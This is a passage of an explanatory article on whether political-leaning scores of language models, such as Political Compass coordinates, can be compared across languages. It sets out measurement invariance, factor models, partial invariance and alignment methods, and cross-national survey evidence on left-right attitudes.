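# Measurement invariance in political bias evaluations of multilingual language models

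## What a political-leaning score of a language model claims

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text how to write replies to prompts. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People ask these chatbots political questions, and since the end of 2022 researchers have studied whether the answers favour one side. The usual method is to give the model a test designed for people and report its position, such as four points left of centre. A political probe is any test that assigns a language model a political position, whether it uses a questionnaire, votes or written text.

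Studies now compare the scores of the same chatbot across the dozens of languages in which it serves users. Such a comparison requires measurement invariance, a property that survey researchers defined for tests on people. It means that respondents who hold the same position give the same answers on average, whatever their group or language. Measurement invariance has three levels of strictness, and only the strictest allows a comparison of average positions. Where invariance fails, two scores can differ even though the underlying positions are the same.

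### From a statement to a coordinate

The best-known probe is the Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire of 62 statements that went online in 2001. Its makers explain on their website, The Political Compass, that they wanted to separate economics from attitudes to authority, which a single left-right line combines. Their example is France's National Front, which is popularly called far right although, they argue, its economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the French Socialist Party's. The test therefore gives an economic score from -10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from -10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). "Libertarian" here refers to personal freedom from authority and implies no view about markets, so a respondent can be both left and libertarian.

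One statement in the Political Compass Test reads "The rich are too highly taxed". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models this statement after the words "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and listed the test's four options, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with no neutral option. Many models chose none of them and instead replied that an AI has no personal opinions or set out the arguments on both sides. The scoring rule assigns no value to either kind of reply.

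Most researchers instruct the model to pick exactly one option. Ten of the twelve early studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed did so. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, also repeated a question up to ten times when the reply contained no usable choice, and used a second language model to match each reply to one of the permitted answers. The score is therefore calculated from forced answers, and the method of forcing them is part of the test.

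The next step turns answers into numbers. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked for a single digit, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree". A table then converts the digit into a weight, because agreement with one statement counts towards the right and agreement with another towards the left. Eighteen statements carry weight on the economic axis and 43 on the social axis; one counts for nothing. The researchers put the whole questionnaire to each model four times, averaged the weights for each statement, added them up and rescaled the sums:

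$$E = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{q} w_q + 0.38, \qquad S = \frac{1}{19.5}\sum_{q} v_q + 2.41$$

Here $w_q$ and $v_q$ are the average economic and social weights of the answers to statement $q$, and $E$ and $S$ are the model's economic and social coordinates. If the economic weights add up to -40, the model's economic coordinate $E$ is -4.62.

The official weights of the Political Compass test are proprietary, but researchers have recovered them by submitting made-up answer sheets to the website and working back from the coordinates it returned. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) did this with 372 random sheets. In its reconstruction, changing one answer from one extreme option to the other shifts the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average for an economic statement, and the social coordinate by 0.47 for a social one. A model that switched from "strongly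 disagree" to "strongly agree" on the statement that the rich are too highly taxed would move roughly one point to the right on a twenty-point scale.

In survey research, the construct is what a test is designed to measure, in this case economic left-right position, which nobody can observe directly. Each statement is an item, and the items, answer options and scoring rule together form the instrument. A latent variable is the unobserved quantity that represents the construct in a statistical model. The analyst assumes that every respondent has some value on it and that this value, plus noise, produces the answers. The compass coordinate is simpler, a weighted sum calculated by a fixed rule. Anyone who reads it as an economic position assumes that the sum tracks the construct, and comparing it across languages requires the further assumption that it does so equally well in each.

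### Other kinds of probe

Bruinsma describes a voting advice application as an online tool that matches voters with parties by their shared positions on a series of issues. When the tool is used to test a language model, the model answers in the voter's place, and the result is its rate of agreement with each party. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports a test in which models answered German statements, in German, using the three official answer options. The statements concern disputes in one country, and the parties themselves supply the positions to which the model's answers are compared.

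Opinion surveys allow a comparison with the public instead of the parties. Researchers ask the model questions that pollsters have already put to large samples, for instance in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys or the World Values Survey, and check whose answers the model's answers resemble. One such collection, OpinionQA, has 1,498 questions from US surveys.

Other researchers ask a model to vote. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's votes with the recorded votes of real parties, then places the model and the parties in the two-dimensional space of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on numbered scales.

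The probes closest to ordinary use let the model write freely and grade the text. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each topic in five versions from charged liberal to charged conservative. A second model graded the replies for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
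- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to engage without good reason

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a paired-prompt method in which the model receives the same request from two opposing sides and a grader compares the two replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), two AI judges instead rated the political direction of answers to American users, from -3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side).

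Zero means something different in each of these designs. On the Political Compass, the scoring rule sets the zero point. On OpenAI's scale, which runs from 0 to 1, zero means that none of the five faults is present, and a high score does not show whether the text leans left or right. On the election scale, zero means balance between two American parties, which has no obvious counterpart in a country with seven parties.

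### The usual result, and the language it came from

Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models, ten times each, in the winter of 2023–24. Most of the models scored left of centre on most of the tests. Their average on the Political Compass Test was about -3.7 on the economic axis and -4.2 on the social axis, which is in the quadrant researchers call libertarian-left. The Nolan Test classified most of the same models as centrist, so their classification depended on the test used.

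Later studies have mostly found that newer models lean in the same direction. Debevc and colleagues systematically varied the wording and format of the questions, and most of their models still fell in the libertarian-left quadrant on average. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) places eight models in the same quadrant based on the arguments in their open-ended answers. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, is usually the outlier, but only mildly. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-play test, seven of eight models leaned left, and Grok's average was slightly to the right, though not by a statistically significant margin. In a 2026 Washington Post test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but one-sided left-leaning answers were still more common, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

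The direction of the lean is well supported, at least in English. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that much of the early work tested models only in English and assumed that the choice of language did not affect the results. A much-cited study by Motoki and colleagues used English prompts even to draw conclusions about Brazilian voters. The companies' own tests also started with English. Anthropic concentrated on current American politics and did not assess other countries. OpenAI started with American English and reports early signs that the main kinds of bias are the same across regions, but its post gives no figures for any other language. Finding the same kinds of bias everywhere would not make their amounts comparable.

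Calling a model "left of centre" also requires a definition of the centre. Debevc and colleagues see no reason to assume that the origin of the Political Compass matches the average citizen's position, either in any one country or across all countries, because what counts as mainstream differs between societies.

### Four readings of one difference

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored further left in French than in English in tests by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, with economic coordinates of -7.4 and -5.7 respectively. This difference has at least four possible explanations, and several may hold at once, so the scores alone are not enough to conclude that the model is more left-wing in French.

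The model may really answer differently in French and English. Its French training text differs from its English training text in volume, framing and the institutions it describes, and the developer may have put more effort into adjusting the English answers. French users would then receive politically different content from English users, as the headline implies.

Alternatively, the two questionnaires may differ. If a translator renders "too highly taxed" as something closer to "heavily taxed", the item describes the tax level instead of complaining about it, and more respondents will agree with it for that reason alone. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the official version in each language for their main comparison and acknowledge that these versions may not be equivalent. The gap between -5.7 and -7.4 therefore reflects the combined effect of the language and the questionnaire version.

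Even when perfectly translated, the statement has a different meaning in each country's politics, because "too highly" refers to a tax rate that the statement does not mention. Someone who thinks the top rate should be 50 percent will agree with the statement in a country where it is 60 percent and disagree where it is 40, without changing their view of redistribution. A model's scores will differ between languages in the same way if its answers fit French tax law when it is prompted in French and American tax law when it is prompted in English.

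Finally, the answer format may affect scores differently across languages, for reasons unrelated to politics. Models can favour certain options in multiple-choice tests, such as whichever comes first, and this tendency may be stronger in one language than in another. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model which always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", whatever the statements were about, would score about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which is well into the authoritarian range. Missing answers can also distort comparisons between languages. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) got more unusable replies in Persian than in English from most of their seven models, so the scores in the two languages were not always based on the same set of answers.

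How a developer should respond to a score difference between languages depends on its cause. The developer could retrain a model that expresses different political views to French users, but if the difference comes from a loose translation of the test, retraining would introduce a slant where there was none. Levy Yeyati and colleagues decline to interpret their figures as evidence that a model holds different beliefs in different languages, and a pair of coordinates is not enough to support that interpretation.

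### Prompt language and national context

Studies often vary prompt language and national context together, though they are distinct. Prompt language is the language the researcher uses to question the model. National context is the party system, institutions and disputes that give a political statement its meaning in a country.

A political label can have different associations within one language. Prompting in Spanish, for example, does not specify whether the context is Spain or Argentina. In Argentina, a *radical* is a supporter of the Radical Civic Union, an old centrist party, while in Spain the word has its dictionary sense. *Libertario* usually refers to Javier Milei's free-market movement in Argentina, but in Spain it is a traditional word for a left-wing anarchist. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used both labels in a side experiment that assigned Argentine political identities to the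 models. They kept this experiment separate from their main estimates because the same label may have different associations in different languages.

Statements without party labels have the same problem. The Political Compass Test includes the statement that controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment. Annual inflation in Argentina passed 200 percent in 2023, while Spain has had one of the highest unemployment rates in the European Union for years. An Argentine and a Spaniard with the same economic principles could reasonably give opposite answers, and a model's single answer in Spanish doesn't refer to either country in particular.

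A researcher can also change the national context while keeping the language fixed, as Motoki and colleagues did when they asked ChatGPT, in English, to answer as a Brazilian voter would. This design removes translation differences, but it measures how ChatGPT represents Brazilian politics in English, which may not match what a Brazilian user sees in Portuguese.

### Who compares scores, and with what

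AI companies use scores to rank models and to show progress. Anthropic compared two of its own models with four competitors, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors. Think tanks and newspapers make similar comparisons for the public. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots political quizzes to see whether they had shifted with politics in Washington. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) presents the Washington Post's results as differences between ChatGPT and Gemini.

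Comparing two models on the same English questions avoids translation problems, but the result holds only for English. That limit matters because *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in its measure as the choice of model did.

Academic studies increasingly compare languages directly. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) tabulates one average score per language, such as -2.2 for Persian and +1.2 for Amharic, which encourages readers to rank languages from left to right. The work on parliamentary votes compares models with parties from several countries on one map.

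Governments have begun to rely on such tests too. A July 2025 presidential order requires US federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models. The memorandum that implements the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), lets agencies ask vendors for the methods and results of their bias evaluations. It also states that benchmarks comparing performance across languages will sometimes be necessary, but it sets no standard for when scores in two languages are comparable.

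## Configural, metric and scalar invariance

The formal definition of measurement invariance covers the whole distribution of answers, not only their average. Mellenbergh introduced it in 1989, and Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, stated it as an equation:

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

Here $x$ stands for the answers, $w$ for the respondent's value on the latent variable, $v$ for the group and $F$ for the distribution of answers. The left side is the distribution for respondents in group $v$ with value $w$, and the right side is the distribution for all respondents with value $w$. The two must match for every value and every group.

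Groups can have different politics even when a questionnaire is invariant. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, stress that comparable scores need not be equal. If French respondents are much further left on average, an invariant questionnaire will record that. Without invariance, a questionnaire can hide a real difference or create a false one.

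Invariance also depends on how the researcher divides the respondents. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but stop being invariant when the analyst splits each sex by age. Similarly, evidence that a questionnaire works the same way in Spanish and English would not establish that it works the same way in Spain and Argentina.

### The factor model

To test the condition, researchers need a model of how a position produces an answer. The usual choice is the linear factor model:

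$$y_{ipg} = \nu_{pg} + \lambda_{pg}\,\eta_{ig} + \varepsilon_{ipg}$$

- $y_{ipg}$ is the answer of respondent $i$ in group $g$ to item $p$.
- $\eta_{ig}$ is the respondent's position on the latent variable, such as economic left-right.
- $\nu_{pg}$ is the intercept, the expected answer of someone at position zero.
- $\lambda_{pg}$ is the loading, the change in the expected answer when the position moves by one unit.
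- $\varepsilon_{ipg}$ is the error, everything else that affects the answer, with an average of zero.

Wu, Li and Zumbo explain invariance in terms of regression lines. For each item, each group has a straight line with position on the horizontal axis and expected answer on the vertical axis. The loading is the line's slope, and the intercept sets its height. If two groups' lines coincide, people with the same position have the same expected answer, whichever group they belong to.

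The average answer to an item in group $g$ is

$$\mu_{pg} = \nu_{pg} + \lambda_{pg}\,\alpha_g$$

where $\alpha_g$ is the group's average position. A researcher observes only $\mu_{pg}$. A higher average in French could come from a different average position, a different intercept or a different loading, and a single item offers no way to tell which.

Several items together help only if something ties the groups' scales to each other, because a latent variable has no natural zero or unit. Suppose an analyst moves the zero and stretches the unit, so that $\eta = a + b\eta^*$. The model then becomes

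$$y = (\nu + \lambda a) + (\lambda b)\,\eta^* + \varepsilon$$

Shifting and rescaling the latent position changes the model's intercept and loading but not its predictions. Within one group, the analyst can fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting the average position to 0 and its variance to 1. If the analyst does this separately for each group, every group has an average of 0 by construction. Equal loadings give the groups a common unit, and equal intercepts give them a common zero.

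### What each level permits

Steenkamp and Baumgartner set out the hierarchy of configural, metric and scalar invariance in a 1998 article on cross-national consumer research, and survey researchers have largely kept their terms. The hierarchy remains the standard way to state what a comparison assumes, although some survey researchers dispute that valid comparisons always require invariance.

| Level | Equal across groups | Comparison between groups |
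|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which dimension | None |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships, and differences within groups |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average positions as well |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Average positions as well |

Configural invariance fails when items group differently across countries. Suppose answers about taxes, trade unions and state ownership rise and fall together in one country, but answers about state ownership go with national pride in another. An "economic" score would measure different things in the two countries. Leitgöb and colleagues conclude that configural invariance alone permits no meaningful comparison between groups, because each group's scale still has its own zero and unit.

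Under metric invariance, one unit of position changes an answer by the same amount everywhere. The intercept then drops out when a researcher subtracts one respondent's expected answer from that of another in the same group:

$$E(y_{1pg}) - E(y_{2pg}) = \lambda_p\,(\eta_{1g} - \eta_{2g})$$

Under metric invariance, gaps between respondents in one group are comparable with gaps in another. Covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients, such as the change in attitudes to immigration with each year of age, are also comparable. For chatbots, metric invariance would support the claim that Grok and ChatGPT are twice as far apart in English as in French, but the claim that ChatGPT is further left in French than in English requires scalar invariance.

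Specialists disagree about whether strict invariance matters. Leitgöb and colleagues see no direct consequences for comparing relationships or average positions, and most applied researchers skip the test. Wu and colleagues consider strict invariance necessary for comparability. Meredith was concerned with hiring and university admissions, where unequal error gives equally qualified applicants from two groups different chances of selection. The same problem would arise if a government accepted only models that scored within one point of zero. A model with a true score of zero would fail more often in the language where its answers were noisier.

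### A worked example

Suppose an item states a right-wing economic view, and higher numbers mean stronger agreement. Its loading is 0.8 in both English and French. Its intercept is 2.0 in English and 2.5 in French, perhaps because the French wording is milder. Someone at position 1 has an expected answer of 2.0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 in English and 2.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.3 in French. The gap is 0.5 for every respondent.

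An analyst who assumed equal intercepts would mistake the 0.5 for a difference in position of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 units. If positions within each language have a standard deviation of 1, French speakers would appear 0.625 standard deviations further right than English speakers with the same views. Comparisons within each language would still be sound, because the expected scores of respondents at positions 0 and 1 differ by 0.8 in both languages.

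Now let the French loading be 0.4 instead:

| Position | Expected answer in English | Expected answer in French | French minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | +0.9 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.9 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | -0.3 |

The respondents at 0 and 1 are still 0.8 apart in English but only 0.4 apart in French, so French speakers look less divided than they are. The gap between the languages now also depends on the respondent's position, shrinking as respondents move right and changing sign at 1.25. Subtracting 0.5 from every French answer would fix the comparison if only the intercepts differed, but when the loadings differ too, a correction that suits a left-wing model would be wrong for a centrist one.

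Over a whole questionnaire, such errors can cancel out or add up. On the Political Compass, Debevc and colleagues put the effect of switching between the extreme options on one statement at 1.11 points, or about 0.37 points per step if the three steps are equal. Loose translations of about five of the 18 economic statements could therefore produce the 1.7-point difference between GPT-5.2's French and English economic scores, if each moved the French answer one step to the left.

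### Testing the levels in order

Researchers estimate loadings and intercepts from the way answers vary together. The standard procedure is multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis, which Jöreskog proposed in 1971. "Confirmatory" means that the analyst specifies in advance which items belong to which dimension. For each group, the model then implies a set of item averages and a table of variances and covariances:

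$$\mu_g = \nu_g + \Lambda_g\alpha_g, \qquad \Sigma_g = \Lambda_g\psi_g\Lambda_g' + \Theta_g$$

The vectors $\mu_g$, $\nu_g$ and $\Lambda_g$ contain the averages, intercepts and loadings of all items. $\psi_g$ is the variance of positions in the group, and $\Theta_g$ contains the error variances. Software searches for the values that bring the implied averages and covariances closest to the observed ones. This requires many respondents per group, and what counts as a respondent when the subject is a language model is a separate question.

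The analyst fits a sequence of models:

1. In the configural model, every group has its own loadings and intercepts.
2. In the metric model, the loadings are the same in all groups.
3. In the scalar model, the intercepts are the same as well.

These models are nested, meaning that each adds restrictions to the one before it. With $P$ items on one dimension and $G$ groups, the metric step adds $(P-1)(G-1)$ equalities and the scalar step adds the same number. These restrictions can only worsen the fit, so the analyst has to judge whether the loss of fit is small enough to accept.

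A chi-square test shows whether the loss of fit exceeds what chance would produce. In large samples, even trivial differences between groups become statistically significant, so most researchers look at changes in two other measures of fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model's misfit with that of a baseline in which the items are unrelated, and a value of 1 indicates perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's degrees of freedom, and a value of 0 indicates perfect fit. By convention, researchers accept the stricter model if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

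These numbers come from simulations, in which researchers generate artificial data with known differences between groups and measure how the indices change. Chen's *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (2007) reports two such studies. The CFI and RMSEA were about equally sensitive to differences in loadings, intercepts and error variances, but the size of the change also depended on the pattern of the differences, so the same threshold can correspond to different amounts of bias. *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* (Meade, Johnson and Braddy, 2008) recommends a CFI limit of 0.002, a fifth of the customary one.

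Most of the simulations used to set the cut-offs had only two groups. With dozens of groups, a single index for the whole model can barely change when one country deviates badly. It can also fall below the threshold because of hundreds of tiny differences that would cancel out in any average. The index doesn't show how much the bias would change a particular country's score in either case.

A more basic limit is that the procedure only detects items that behave differently from the others. Because the latent variable has no natural zero, the procedure cannot detect a shift that all items share, so a set of translations that all shift answers in the same direction could pass. Suppose every French intercept is higher than its English counterpart by 0.625 times the item's loading. The answers would look exactly like those of a population that is 0.625 units further right and has unchanged intercepts.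 All three models would fit, and the analyst would report a false difference. To rule this out, researchers need information from outside the questionnaire, such as anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people whom all respondents rate.

### Questionnaires with four answer options

The linear model treats answers as points on a continuous scale, whereas the Political Compass Test offers four ordered options. Statisticians handle these by assuming an unobserved inclination to agree, $y^*$, which thresholds cut into categories:

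$$y^*_{ip} = \lambda_p\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ip}, \qquad y_{ip} = k \ \text{ if } \ \tau_{p,k} < y^*_{ip} \le \tau_{p,k+1}$$

With answers scored from 0 to 3, each item has three finite thresholds, $\tau_{p,1}$ to $\tau_{p,3}$, with $\tau_{p,0} = -\infty$ and $\tau_{p,4} = \infty$. The thresholds replace the intercept, so comparing averages requires equal thresholds as well as equal loadings.

Thresholds can differ even when the statement is translated perfectly, because the answer options are translated too. Suppose a respondent's inclination averages 0.8, with normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. If the threshold for "strongly agree" is 1.0 in English, the respondent chooses that option 42 percent of the time. In a language with a more emphatic phrase for it, the threshold might be 1.5, and the respondent would choose it only 24 percent of the time. The average answer would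 drop by 0.18 on the 0-to-3 scale. Respondents who firmly disagree with the statement would hardly be affected, so the distortion depends on the respondent's position, much as it does with unequal loadings.

Forced choices also make noise matter more. Meredith considered yes-or-no answers that arise when an underlying response crosses a threshold. Respondents with the same position are equally likely to answer yes in every group only if the underlying responses meet the strict level, which includes equal error variances. A respondent whose inclination averages one unit above the threshold for agreeing will agree 84 percent of the time if the error has a standard deviation of 1, but 69 percent of the time if it has a standard deviation of 2, so the same position looks more moderate.

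A language model that answers less consistently in Persian than in English could appear closer to the centre in Persian for that reason alone. Averaging over repeated runs, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues did, makes the estimate steadier but does not remove the pull towards the middle. A statistical model can estimate the noise in each group and correct for it, at least when items have more than two options, whereas a coordinate calculated from a fixed table of weights has no such correction.

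The scale of $y^*$ is also arbitrary. Software fixes either the error variance or the total variance of each item at 1, and Leitgöb and colleagues warn that invariance under one convention does not imply invariance under the other. Researchers may therefore reach different conclusions about invariance from the same answers.

### Differential item functioning

Researchers in educational testing approached the same problem through item response theory, which models the probability of each answer directly. One common version for ordered options is

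$$P(y_{ip} \ge k \mid \eta_i) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[-a_p(\eta_i - b_{pk})]}$$

The discrimination $a_p$ corresponds to the loading. The difficulty $b_{pk}$ is the position at which a respondent has an even chance of answering $k$ or higher. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, applied both approaches to mood ratings from Minnesota and China. They found that factor analysis, like item response theory, requires at least partial invariance before the two groups can be put on a common scale.

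An item shows differential item functioning when people from different groups who hold the same position answer it differently. This is uniform if only the item's difficulty differs between groups, as in the worked example with unequal intercepts, and non-uniform if its discrimination differs, as in the example with loadings of 0.8 and 0.4.

Analysts can search for it with a model that separates two routes from group to answer:

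$$y_{ip} = \nu_p + \lambda_p\eta_i + \beta_p x_i + \varepsilon_{ip}, \qquad \eta_i = \gamma x_i + \zeta_i$$

Let $x_i$ be 1 for a French speaker and 0 for an English speaker, and let $\zeta_i$ be the part of the position that language does not explain. Then $\gamma$ is the real difference in average position between the two groups, and $\beta_p$ is the difference in answers to item $p$ between French and English speakers with the same position. In the worked example with equal loadings, $\beta_p$ is 0.5. The method needs fewer respondents than a multiple-group analysis. In its standard form it assumes equal loadings, so it misses non-uniform differences unless the analyst adds an interaction between position and group. The analyst normally also has to set $\beta_p$ to zero for at least one item, called an anchor, because otherwise a shift in every item would be indistinguishable from $\gamma$.

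Meredith traces item bias mainly to secondary traits that an item measures unintentionally. Groups that differ on a secondary trait answer differently even when they hold the same position on the main one, and a better translation would not remove this bias. The Political Compass statement on inflation and unemployment is a plausible example, since answers may also depend on a group's experience of inflation.

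### When full invariance fails

Survey data rarely support full invariance, according to Leitgöb and colleagues, and statisticians have developed several ways to compare groups without it. Each replaces the assumption that every item is invariant with a weaker assumption about how items differ across groups.

Suppose three items each have a loading of 0.8 in both languages, and English and French speakers have the same average position, 0. The English intercepts are all 2.0, and the French intercepts are 2.5, 2.0 and 2.0. The raw average over the three items is then 0.17 higher in French, although the average positions are the same.

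Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén proposed partial invariance in 1989. The analyst gives the deviant item its own French intercept, keeps the other two intercepts equal, and uses those two items to link the languages. In the example, the estimated difference in position then falls to zero, the correct value. A common rule requires at least two items per dimension with equal loadings and intercepts across groups. Some studies found that this was not enough, but Pokropek and colleagues found it sufficient under various conditions in a detailed 2019 simulation.

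The correction assumes that the two linking items are invariant. Analysts usually find the deviant items by releasing the restriction that most worsens the model's fit and repeating the process, which involves some subjective choices. The correction also applies only to the position that the statistical model estimates, so a coordinate such as the Political Compass score still includes the deviant item at full weight.

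The alignment method, which Asparouhov and Muthén published in 2014, automates the search. It starts from the configural model, in which the analyst can choose any average and variance for each group's positions without changing the fit. An algorithm then picks the averages and variances that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible, by minimising

$$\sum_p \sum_{g<h} \sqrt{N_g N_h}\,\big[f(\lambda_{pg} - \lambda_{ph}) + f(\nu_{pg} - \nu_{ph})\big], \qquad f(x) = \sqrt[4]{x^2 + \epsilon}$$

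where $N_g$ and $N_h$ are the sample sizes of the two groups and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Leaving $\epsilon$ aside, $f$ is the square root of the difference, so one large difference costs less than several medium ones. In the example, a latent difference of zero leaves one intercept gap of 0.5, at a cost of about 0.71. A latent difference of 0.625 would close that gap and open gaps of 0.5 in the other two items, at a cost of about 1.41. The algorithm chooses zero, which is correct.

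If two of the three French intercepts had been 2.5, the same calculation would have given 0.625, which is wrong. Alignment assumes that the true pattern is the one with the fewest differences. Leitgöb and colleagues' rule of thumb is that it works when fewer than 20 percent of the loadings and intercepts differ, though it has sometimes worked when half of them did. The aligned model always fits exactly as well as the configural one, so good fit is no evidence that the assumption holds.

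Approximate Bayesian invariance assumes instead that nearly all loadings and intercepts differ a little between groups. The analyst gives these differences a prior distribution centred on zero with a small variance. A variance of 0.01, for example, corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1, so the analyst expects about 95 percent of the differences to lie within 0.2 of zero. The estimates then combine this prior with the data.

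The method works well when there are many small differences that cancel each other out. An intercept difference of 0.5 would lie five standard deviations from zero under that prior, so the estimation would pull it towards the average and distort the estimates for the sound items to compensate. Simulations have not settled which prior variance to use, and the choice can change the ranking of countries even when the model fits well. Leitgöb and colleagues therefore advise analysts to justify the variance they choose and repeat the analysis with other variances.

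Both alignment and approximate invariance assume that most groups resemble one another. Countries often fall into clusters instead, by region or religion, and the largest cluster then becomes the standard for the rest. If a study tested a chatbot in fifteen European languages and five Asian ones, the European versions of the items would probably count as normal and the Asian versions as deviant. One alternative is mixture multigroup factor analysis, which sorts groups into clusters with the same loadings and intercepts. Comparisons are then safe only within a cluster. Another alternative is to let loadings and intercepts vary randomly across groups and try to explain the variation with features of the countries, which requires at least 30 to 50 groups.

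### Trust in scientists in 68 countries

Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions about their trust in scientists. Twelve items measured four dimensions of trustworthiness: competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) tests whether the country scores behind the resulting ranking are comparable.

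| Model | CFI | Change | RMSEA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.956 | | 0.077 | |
| Metric | 0.950 | -0.006 | 0.077 | 0.000 |
| Scalar | 0.921 | -0.029 | 0.090 | +0.013 |

Each step added 536 equality constraints. Yang and Ma accepted metric invariance and rejected scalar invariance, so the data supported comparisons of relationships but not of national averages. The scalar result depended on the fit index, because the CFI fell by almost three times the permitted amount while the change in RMSEA stayed just within its limit of 0.015. Even the metric model would have failed under Meade and colleagues' stricter CFI limit.

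Fit also varied widely between countries, which was not visible in the overall figures. When Yang and Ma fitted the four-dimensional model to each country separately, with survey weights, the CFI was 0.984 in the United States, 0.761 in Ghana and 0.591 in Albania. Only 37 of the 68 countries met the more lenient of two standards for acceptable fit. Without the weights, 56 did, and Ghana's CFI rose to 0.969. Some of the apparent failure therefore came from the way the weights adjusted small national samples rather than from how people understood the questions.

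The researchers then tried partial invariance and alignment. The partial invariance model did not converge, meaning that the software found no stable solution. In the main analysis, alignment gave acceptable results for benevolence and openness but not for competence and integrity. The integrity failure carries more weight, because integrity also failed in all five alternative versions of the analysis, while competence passed in all of them. Still, there is little evidence that people in different countries really understood the integrity questions differently. In the version with 37 countries, the procedure flagged only about 1 percent of integrity's loadings and 5 percent of its intercepts, but a quality statistic that should be close to 1 was about -62,000. That value suggests that the calculation broke down, so it is a poor guide to the size of any differences.

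After alignment, 62 of the 68 countries had a different rank than in the original study, with a median shift of three places and a maximum of 15. Most of this change came from dropping the competence and integrity items. Averaging the six remaining items without alignment also moved 62 countries by a median of three places. Alignment on its own changed the rank of 36 countries, by a median of one place.

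That small effect is less reassuring than it seems. Yang and Ma replaced the alignment procedure's usual square-root function with a quadratic one because the quality statistic they relied on works better with it. A quadratic function penalises one large difference more than several small ones, so the algorithm spreads a deviant item's error over all the items. In the three-item example above, it would estimate a latent difference of about 0.21, which is the raw difference of 0.17 divided by the loading. When the loadings within a dimension are similar, as they were here, aligned scores will largely reproduce the ranking of the raw scores even if some items are biased.

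The original study also found that people with more populist attitudes towards science trusted scientists less. This association disappeared with the aligned scores, and the unaligned six-item scores gave statistically similar results. The association disappeared because the six items no longer covered competence and integrity, so the score measured a narrower kind of trust.

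## What cross-national surveys found about left and right

Using a questionnaire to give a language model a single left-right score means assuming that opinions on different issues go together. In American politics, for example, people expect someone who wants more redistribution to also accept abortion and immigration. Surveys of ordinary citizens show that this pattern is far from universal and is reversed in some countries.

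### Economic and cultural conservatism

The largest test uses the World Values Survey, which has questioned national samples in repeated waves since the early 1980s. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, analysed 325,802 respondents in 229 samples from 99 nations, surveyed between 1989 and 2014. They measured cultural conservatism by attitudes to sexual morality (abortion and homosexuality), immigration and women's role in the workforce, and economic conservatism by attitudes to social welfare and private ownership of business. They then correlated each cultural attitude with each economic attitude within each nation, which made six pairs.

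All six average correlations were slightly negative, between -0.013 and -0.058. Depending on the pair, the correlation was significantly negative in 34 to 58 percent of nations, meaning that culturally conservative people in those nations tended to lean left on economics. It was significantly positive in only 7 to 21 percent. Malka and colleagues interpret the negative pattern as a contrast between protection and freedom. Some people want the state to protect both traditional norms and living standards, while others want it to intervene in neither.

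The reversal is clearest in countries that were under communist rule during the Cold War. The table shows the percentage of countries with a significant correlation in each direction.

| Cultural attitude | Economic attitude | Post-communist: negative | Post-communist: positive | Other nations: negative | Other nations: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual morality | Social welfare | 77.8 | 3.7 | 22.5 | 19.7 |
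| Sexual morality | Business ownership | 66.7 | 3.7 | 23.2 | 27.5 |
| Immigration | Social welfare | 80.0 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 16.1 |
| Immigration | Business ownership | 84.0 | 0.0 | 46.4 | 10.7 |
| Women's role | Social welfare | 51.9 | 7.4 | 31.0 | 14.1 |
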